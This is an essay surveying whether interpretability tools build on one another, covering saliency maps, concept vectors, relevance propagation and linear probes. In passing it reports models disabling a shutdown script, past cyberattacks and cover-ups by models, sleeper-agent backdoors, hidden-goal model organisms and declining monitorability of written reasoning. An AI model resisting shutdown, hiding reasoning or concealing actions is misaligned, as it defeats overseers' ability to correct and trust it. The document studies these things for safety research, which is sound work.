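# Do interpretability tools build on one another?

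## What interpretability tools are and what it means for them to compound

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the process that trains a large language model, but nobody writes the resulting program, which consists of billions of numbers. Even the people who trained the model cannot tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability tools are methods for turning numbers from inside a network into something a person can read, test or change. Researchers have introduced many such tools over the past decade or so and have since lost interest in several of them. This raises the question of whether the tools compound, meaning whether existing tools help researchers make new ones faster.

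Mechanistic interpretability is the best-known part of the field. Elhage and colleagues (2021) described it as an attempt to reverse engineer a network's computations, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) revisits that passage to ask what the field was originally for.

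### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. The model then runs through its layers in order. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"), which processes each position by itself. Both parts read the current list and add their output to it:

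stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The parts add to the list rather than overwrite it, so a late layer can often still read what an early layer put there. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

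A neuron in a language model is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In the standard design it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Early researchers hoped to find one concept per neuron, but they often found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

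Researchers therefore began to look for concepts in patterns across many neurons. *The Story So Far*, Astral Codex Ten's guide to the field for general readers, has a toy example with three neurons. In it, the average activations over many texts about cats are [0.8, 0, 0.35], and the arrow from zero to that point is the cat direction. Researchers can score a new text by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number and adding the products. A text with activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores about 0.67 and one with [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores about 0.04, so the first text is more likely to be about cats. (In practice, researchers usually also subtract the average over texts about other things.) A feature is a unit of meaning that a tool finds inside a network, usually a direction of this kind.

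Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. In the guide's example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this gains nothing, but ten neurons form 45. If "cat" and "bread" are both active, however, all three neurons fire, and "chair" seems to be active too. Because of this interference, the scheme only works well when few concepts are active at once, which is why so many tools look for sparse explanations, with most features at zero. Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model at the center of much early work. If he is right, some of the tools below solve a smaller problem than their makers thought.

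### Seven families of tools

- Saliency maps, concept vectors and network dissection come from work on image models: a saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected an answer, a concept vector is a direction for a concept that a person chose in advance, and network dissection matches neurons to labeled objects and textures.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property off activations, such as whether a statement is true.
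- Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change what it does.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary; its relatives are the transcoder, which imitates what a layer computes, the crosscoder, which has one dictionary for several layers or models, and the attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt.
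- Tools that put internal states into words include lenses, which are fixed maps from an intermediate activation to words in the model's vocabulary, and activation verbalizers, which are language models that learn to describe another model's activations in text.
- Neuron-level analysis goes back to single neurons and tries to explain them directly, without a second network in between.
- An investigator agent is an AI agent that uses several of these tools to examine another model.

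### Choosing tools by what they can do

Whether tools accumulate depends partly on how researchers choose which ones to make. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 1, 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team had stopped trying to reverse engineer models completely. Their overall aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in all areas, to go well for humanity. They now consider work in scope if it either uses a model's internals or explains its behavior, whereas they used to require both.

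A focused project under this approach starts with a distant goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as finding hidden goals in powerful future systems. Those systems don't exist yet, so the researchers pick a proxy task, one that they can attempt and measure now and that tracks the distant goal. In this example, one group trains a model organism, a model with a known unwanted trait, to pursue a hidden goal, and a second group tries to find that goal without being told what it is. Success on a good proxy task would change your mind about how close the distant goal is. The team warns that people can overfit to any such task. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a careless benchmark but miss strategic deception.

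Then the researchers try the simplest methods first (prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering) and design something new only when these fail. The team's own study of shutdown resistance needed only prompting and reading the model's reasoning, without examining activations. Models solving math problems in a computer terminal sometimes disabled a script that would have shut them down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and saw that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When they rewrote the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied.

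Exploratory projects also have a place, but they get a fixed period, which Google DeepMind aims to keep to two weeks, and then must produce a testable prediction. In one project supervised by the team, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model before and after training for step-by-step reasoning. The two versions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. This suggested that the original model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to do it. So they let the original model write, had the reasoning model decide when it should backtrack, and used a steering vector to make it do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Steering was one component of an experiment about something else, which is the kind of use one would hope to see if tools build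 on each other.

Trying simple methods first keeps probes and steering in constant use and requires new, complicated tools to beat them, which SAEs often failed to do on the team's proxy tasks. But it disadvantages tools that might need several rounds of development before they beat simpler ones. Google DeepMind reports that Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, works somewhat differently, finding objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

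A year later Anthropic changed course too. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term program to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it had moved toward research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science on how models think and generalize, but at different levels of abstraction than before.

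Lindsey's reasons come largely from changes in the models. One is that monitorability, the ability to catch problems by reading what a model writes, is declining. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write out less of their thinking, tools that inspect activations become more urgent. Another reason is past misbehavior, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. People need to find out why models did these things, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

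### Who says that the tools build on each other

The belief that useful tools lead to better tools is common in this literature, though authors seldom argue for it. Google DeepMind comes close in a hiring post for its applied interpretability team, but it expresses only a hedged hope that pragmatic work "may get us closer" to more ambitious kinds of interpretability. It also gives a more concrete example. Arthur Conmy had worked on safety measures that rely on the internals of production models, which required him to solve awkward engineering problems in the heavily optimized code that runs Gemini. Later projects can use that infrastructure with much less effort.

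*A Pragmatic Vision* leaves the idea mostly implicit. Its "stepping stones" are intermediate goals, and one goal could follow another without any tool carrying over. The paper comes closer to the idea when it welcomes infrastructure and datasets that speed up later work. It also says that anyone who already has trained transcoders and can easily generate attribution graphs should treat them as a standard tool, so which methods count as simple depends on what has already been built. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind also counts the search for good proxy tasks as infrastructure, and expects tool-using interpretability agents to keep improving.

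Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, is in the other camp and makes the point most plainly. He defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and argues that studying a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2. (These are OpenAI's first two GPT language models, from 2018 and 2019.) Gao offers some evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior of a language model with a circuit (a set of connected parts) containing over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His group's newer method explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also passes a slightly stricter ablation test, in which the researchers switch off everything outside the circuit and check that the behavior survives. Gao concedes that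 the comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer method trains special models to be interpretable, while the older work explained an existing one.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) responds to both camps by proposing to train AI assistants on tasks such as predicting a model's behavior from its activations, and to improve them with more data and computing power. A tool like this could get better every year without much help from earlier tools. The belief that tools compound is vaguer still in public advocacy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in an essay that recent breakthroughs have convinced him the field is on the right track toward something like an MRI for AI, but he takes for granted that the breakthroughs lead there. An Astral Codex Ten guide gives nearly the opposite account, in which researchers gave up on a favorite technique and "went back to the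 drawing board". But the same guide describes Anthropic using both linear probes and SAEs in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, so the older tools were still in use.

### Four tests and a counterfactual

Two tools can look alike or share a vocabulary even if little in the later one comes from the earlier one. Four tests help identify what, if anything, the later tool took from the earlier one.

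Artifact reuse means that later work runs on an earlier tool's code, trained weights or data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a pair of language models. The first turns an activation into a text description, and the second turns the description back into an activation. The researchers released their training code and trained models for popular open models. The release makes reuse possible, but reuse happens only when other people's work runs on that code or those models.

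Design inheritance is looser. A later method keeps the mathematical form or training objective of an earlier one. Researchers train an SAE to reproduce the activations at one place in a network. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes training a similar sparse model to predict the activations at a later place instead, which produced an early form of the transcoder. The J++ lens, described in the October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), is a closer case. It improves on the Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes in an intermediate activation would affect the model's output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so the J++ lens sorts activations into clusters and gives the noisy ones little weight. It also adopts an improvement from the R-lens, a rival method. The J++ lens is still one linear map per layer, and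 users of the Jacobian lens can swap it in.

In lesson inheritance, later researchers inherit knowledge of what can go wrong, in the form of checks, baselines and known failures that earlier work established. For example, training a model so that few neurons fire at a time may not cure polysemantic neurons. In the 2024 updates, Brian Chen and Chris Olah describe a small model trained this way in which one neuron still responded to three unrelated kinds of text. No other neuron distinguished the three, but the model did so by combining that neuron with the rest of the residual stream, which means the training had moved the superposition somewhere harder to deal with. Anthropic had already turned away from this kind of training because of a similar counterexample. A later group that checks for the problem inherits the lesson even if it uses none of Anthropic's code.

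The most demanding test is capability gain, where a tool that depended on an earlier one makes a fixed task possible, less resource-intensive or more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with their new tool beat the baselines on a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. It is less clear whether the tool depended on an earlier one. Like an SAE, it passes an activation through a bottleneck and tries to reconstruct it. But its bottleneck is ordinary text, and the parts that write the text and reconstruct the activation both start as copies of the language model under study, so one could argue that the tool depended far more on good language models than on SAEs.

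All four tests depend on whether the later tool would have worked about as well without the earlier one. If it would, a shared design or a citation is little evidence of compounding. The main alternative explanation to rule out is better models. Nanda points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that steering a model against evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is in a test, became possible only once models were capable enough to show the behavior. A field can look more productive simply because the models it studies have become more interesting. Researchers can't rerun history, but they can remove the borrowed component and measure how much worse the tool performs, compare the tool with a baseline that doesn't build on the earlier one, or look for a group that arrived at the same method independently.

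### Adding up and compounding

Tools accumulate if the number of usable ones grows. They compound if existing tools also help researchers build new ones faster, by enough to outpace the loss of old tools that fall out of use. A field could accumulate tools for decades without compounding if every new tool took as much work as the last.

Tools also leave the stock, or seem to. Replacement means that a new tool takes over an old one's job. The J++ lens may replace its predecessor in this way, though it keeps most of the predecessor's design. Abandonment means that people stop using a tool and nothing takes over its job. One team's loss of interest isn't enough for that. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research, but the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still introduced a new SAE variant. Rediscovery means that researchers reinvent a tool that the field had forgotten or never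 noticed, which adds a new name to the literature but little to the stock.

A sum with invented numbers shows how much the rate of loss matters. Suppose a field has ten tools, each existing tool leads to 0.3 new ones a year, and 20% fall out of use each year. The stock then grows by 10% a year and reaches 10 × 1.1⁵, or about 16, after five years. If 50% fall out of use, it shrinks by 20% a year, to 10 × 0.8⁵, or about 3, although every surviving tool is as fertile as before. For comparison, take a field that makes three new tools a year however many it already has:

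| Illustrative stock after five years, starting from ten tools | 20% lost each year | 50% lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 new tools a year per existing tool | about 16 | about 3 |
| 3 new tools a year regardless of the stock | about 13 | about 6 |

At the lower rate of loss, the compounding field would have 16 tools after five years and the other field 13, a difference that is hard to detect. After twenty years they would have about 67 and 15. Most of the tools used on language models are too new for such a difference to show, so counting tools can't yet settle whether they compound. The count also depends on how we define a loss. If everyone switches from the Jacobian lens to the J++ lens, that counts as one tool lost and one gained, even though the new tool still uses nearly everything in the old one.

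## Saliency maps, concept vectors and network dissection after image models

Interpretability tools for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "zebra" or "fire engine", are about a decade old, which makes them older than most tools for language models. That should be enough time to see whether later work built on the image tools.

### Which pixels mattered

The simplest kind of saliency map, the heat map of a picture's most influential pixels, uses the gradient. If S is the network's score for one class and xᵢ is the value of pixel i, then:

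saliency of pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

This is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the value for every pixel.

The gradient can miss a pixel that has already had its full effect. Suppose the score rises one for one with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At full brightness, 1, the gradient is zero, even though the pixel accounts for the whole score. Integrated gradients fixes this by starting from a baseline picture b, usually all black, and gradually fading in the real one:

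attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ on the way from b to x)

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the pixel gets the full score of 0.5. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. Computing them takes many backward passes instead of one.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. Under the simplest rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to its activation, they receive 3 and 1. Other rules reduce noise or favor positive contributions, and users choose a rule for each type of layer.

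Another variant, guided backpropagation, computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Yet another, Grad-CAM, uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarser heat map.

### The 2018 sanity checks

Researchers had many saliency methods to choose from and often judged them by how sensible the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the pictures depended on anything the network had learned.

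"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" first tested the maps by replacing trained weights with random ones. It randomized Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, in 17 steps from the output down to the input, and compared the maps with the originals at each step. It also randomized one layer at a time, and repeated the test on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The second test shuffled the training labels of the digit and clothing datasets and trained new networks until they had memorized over 95% of the wrong labels. A map that explains how pictures relate to their labels should look very different for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels.

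Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, barely changed when the weights were randomized. In integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies by the input, and a photograph is still visible after being multiplied by random numbers.

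The maps that failed also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail are unsuitable for debugging a model, and that looking at the maps is a poor way to identify them.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a digit is the only object in its image, so a map might correctly highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. They designed tasks in which the maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each image joined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed. Its maps highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on this task, but both photos for two comparison networks that had never learned it.

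*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found a problem with the scoring. The test gives higher scores to maps that change more under randomization, so maps of pure noise, which change completely every time, score extremely well. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behavior intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot respond to it, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomization. The paper also used a different test, which blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods on this test, although they had done worse under randomization.

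Both replies accept that an explanation of a model should depend on the model, but they undermine the use of the 2018 checks to rank or reject methods. Failing a check is a good reason to investigate a method, but the failure can come from the task or from how similarity is measured, and passing proves little.

### Concept vectors

A saliency map shows which parts of one picture affected a classifier's output, but not what the classifier detected there or whether it does the same for other pictures. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept that the user chooses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses stripes and zebras as its example. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier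 to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points toward the striped side.

The next step is to find out whether the network uses this direction when it recognizes zebras. If a is the layer's activations for a zebra photo and h(a) is the resulting zebra score, the sensitivity to stripes is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along v:

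sensitivity = limit of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε as ε goes to zero = (gradient of h at a) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which this number is positive. Suppose a layer has only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients for four zebra photos are as follows:

| Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
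| (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. The 0.2 counts as much as the 2.0, because the score ignores size.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one network, this test ruled out "dotted", which had falsely seemed important for identifying zebras.

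The TCAV paper also compared TCAV with saliency maps on a task where the researchers roughly knew the answer. They trained networks on photos with captions printed in the image, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. TCAV scores closely tracked that reliance. Fifty people used saliency maps to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more to a network. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. TCAV also helped explain why a medical model often rated mild diabetic eye disease as moderate. In mild cases, the model gave weight to a kind of aneurysm that is more typical of moderate ones.

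### Labeling units, and drawing what they respond to

Network dissection works through the network's own units and looks for a concept that fits each one. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset of pictures called Broden, with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the dataset, and treated the regions above it as the unit's active region. Then they compared that region with each labeled concept:

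overlap score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

The score uses pixel counts from the whole dataset. If a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and "lamp" covers 1,500, with an overlap of 200, the score is 200/2,300, or about 0.09. That is above the cutoff of 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector unless another concept scores higher. The cutoff is lenient, but the researchers report that changing it leaves the networks' ranking stable. Human raters accepted the automatic labels for 71% of the interpretable units in the highest layer they examined, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

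Bau and colleagues also used the method to test an earlier study's finding that individual units are no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. They randomly rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer, which mixes the units together but keeps all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so in that network, at least, individual units were easier to interpret than random mixtures.

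Feature visualization, another way to study a unit, starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to make the unit respond more strongly. The resulting picture is supposed to show what the unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raised serious doubts about the method by adding a small circuit to an image classifier. The circuit distinguishes photographs from synthetic images and switches the classifier's behavior accordingly. They could then make the visualizations show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ordinary photos fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

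Nobody expects most networks to contain such a trick, so the team also tested an unmodified one. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photos do. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as different from those for cat photos as the activations for photos of other classes were. The team also proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest doesn't let you predict it elsewhere, even approximately, unless you already know a great deal about it. Visualizations therefore can't be guaranteed to explain a black-box network, though the proof doesn't show that they mislead in every practical case. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them alongside real examples for exploration, but not to confirm a hypothesis.

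These image tools did build on one another. The TCAV team took some of its concepts from Bau's dataset and checked its vectors with the code of DeepDream, a feature visualization program. Geirhos's group based the check it ran on photographs partly on the 2018 tests. Been Kim co-wrote the papers behind both that check and the 2018 tests, as well as TCAV, so some of this borrowing came through a shared author.

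### Relevance propagation in language models

LRP, which dates from 2015, has had the clearest second career. To find out which parts of a language model produce a behavior, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component, so there is a quick approximation called attribution patching:

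estimated effect = (activation on prompt 2 − activation on prompt 1) · (gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation)

The second factor is a saliency gradient, taken at an internal component instead of a pixel. In deep networks it is just as noisy as a pixel gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced it with the coefficients that LRP uses to pass relevance backward, and called the result relevance patching. In practice, the method treats some quantities, such as the attention weights and the normalization divisor, as constants during the backward pass. It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

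The tests of relevance patching used sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the park. Ben gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Anna". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, relevance patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of real patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. This is an extreme case, but relevance patching did better across all eight models.

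Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that they concurrently developed the same method, relevance patching. They used it to find which neurons make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, and compared it with integrated gradients, which most earlier work on such circuits had used. Relevance patching performed better in almost all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to account for the behavior almost perfectly.

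Both teams took their rules from LRP, so their arriving at the same method doesn't suggest, as it normally would, that no particular earlier method was essential. The experiments also replace only the part that came from LRP and keep everything else fixed, which is close to the ideal test of whether the method depends on it.

The transfer depended on people continuing to work on LRP in the meantime. Researchers had to work out rules for attention and for the type of normalization that transformers use. *RelP*'s lead author and a co-author on Binder's 2022 defense of LRP both work in the machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin, and Neel Nanda joined from the language-model side. If the field had used the 2018 checks to decide which methods to keep, LRP would have been a candidate for removal.

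The lenses of 2026 also use LRP. The J++ lens adopted it from a rival method, the R-lens, for the backward passes that estimate how an activation affects the output. Anthropic reports that the J++ lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. Since the J++ lens also groups activations and filters out spurious words, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain over the original lens comes from LRP.

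### The checks outlived the pictures

The idea behind the 2018 tests has spread further than any of the methods they examined. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) cite Adebayo's work and apply the same check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with up to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the usual scores for how well a language model can explain the features were similar for both. These scores did not reflect a difference in the features. Most features in the random models responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the trained models became more abstract in later layers.

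*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) resembles the 2018 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* in title and logic, but it randomizes part of the tool instead of the model. The researchers held either the directions of an SAE's features or the patterns that trigger them at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normally trained SAE, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features match known concepts.

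TCAV's safeguard, a comparison with random sets of examples, is also still in use. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes an instrument for reading a model's neurons. The instrument must go through nine checks on each new model, and one of the two pass-or-fail checks follows TCAV's comparison.

The later influence of the concept vector itself is harder to trace. Researchers using linear probes also train a linear classifier on activations and keep its direction, but probes came first, and Kim and colleagues credit them. Steering vectors look like a descendant of concept vectors. TCAV's formula measures the effect of nudging the activations along the concept vector v by an infinitely small ε, while steering uses a large ε and lets the model run. Yet neither Heap and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues list any steering work from before 2022. Their lists are brief and appear in papers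 about other topics, so they are weak evidence against a link. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who co-wrote the TCAV paper, also co-wrote an influential 2023 paper on steering language models, so at least some people knew both lines of work. Kim and colleagues also point to older work on directions in word embeddings and image generators, and later researchers could have got the idea directly from that work.

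Network dissection has a similar successor in automated neuron descriptions, where a language model reads the texts that activate a unit and proposes a label. The goal is the same, but Heap and colleagues trace the approach only through research on language models, so it looks more like rediscovery than inheritance. Feature visualization had more influence on later work. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how Chris Olah and others developed findings from feature visualization into the "Circuits" program, the start of modern mechanistic interpretability.

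Researchers still make saliency maps for image models. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) introduced an attribution method and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures using the step-by-step randomization test from 2018. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did the same for maps from a newer type of image classifier. A review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, lists saliency maps, Grad-CAM and even guided backpropagation among the most widely used explanation methods, but gives no usage figures.

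### Verdict on the four tests

| | Artifact reuse | Design inheritance | Lesson inheritance | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency methods, including LRP | not shown | strong: relevance patching, R-lens, J++ lens | strong: randomization checks for SAEs | strong: relevance patching |
| TCAV | not shown | plausible for steering, but unproven | yes: comparison with random concepts | not shown |
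| Network dissection | yes, within image research | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Feature visualization | yes, within image research | not shown | not shown | not shown |

Image tools therefore did contribute to work on language models, mostly through mathematics and experimental discipline rather than code or data. Relevance patching is the only case to meet the hardest test, because accuracy on a fixed task rose sharply with the same amount of compute, and the borrowed part was responsible for the gain. Because it came ten years after LRP, this single success is good evidence that tools can accumulate but weak evidence that they compound.

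## Linear probes

The linear classifier in TCAV is a form of linear probe, a tool that researchers were already using to find out what information a layer contains. The basic method has hardly changed since, and AI companies now run probes on live traffic.

### Training a probe

Researchers train a probe on labeled examples, such as true and false statements. From an example's activations x at one layer, the probe computes:

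score = w · x + b

Here w is a direction, with one weight per activation, and b is a constant. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Every local optimum of this problem is also a global one, so training reliably finds the best fit. Difference of means skips this fitting and sets w to the average activations of the true statements minus those of the false ones, usually with the cutoff halfway between the two groups.

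The two methods can disagree. Suppose a layer has only two activations:

| Statement | Activations | Difference-of-means score | Logistic regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, long | (7, 5) | 14 | 2 |
| true, short | (3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| false, long | (5, 5) | 10 | −2 |
| false, short | (1, 1) | 2 | −2 |

The averages are (5, 3) for true statements and (3, 3) for false ones, so difference of means gives w = (2, 0) and a cutoff of 8. This probe misclassifies the short true statement and the long false one because the first activation also rises with length. Logistic regression can use the second activation to cancel out the effect of length. With w = (2, −2) and b = −2, it assigns a probability of 0.88 to both true statements and 0.12 to both false ones.

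With thousands of activations and few examples, however, logistic regression can find a direction that separates the groups by chance. Difference of means is less flexible and sometimes works very well. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers built a probe from paired "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Its AUROC for detecting triggered misbehavior was over 99%. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.) The researchers think the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have worked, so naturally arising deception could be much harder to detect.

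### From thermometers to control tasks

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its usual name and compared probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without affecting the system. They attached probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each to predict the picture's class. The error rate fell almost steadily, from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. Later layers can't add information about the picture, so they must be rearranging the existing information into a form a linear classifier can use.

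Alain and Bengio also probed an untrained digit classifier, whose weights were random. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% over its layers, so an accurate probe doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. They also warned that a probe with too many inputs might fit even random labels, which would make its readings meaningless.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for that worry in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, an early language model, and probes that labeled each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the same 45 tags, so if "cat" was assigned "verb", it was labeled a verb in every sentence. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word.

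selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorize almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make the word easier to identify.

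Some papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that random word labels look nothing like natural language, so the best model for the task is a pure memorizer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but another test suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

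Researchers still use and adapt the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing position. The paper therefore compares each probe with a control that shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

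### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. To find out whether the model uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and measured the effect on the model's output. For one probe direction w, the new activations are:

x′ = x − [(x · w) / (w · w)] w

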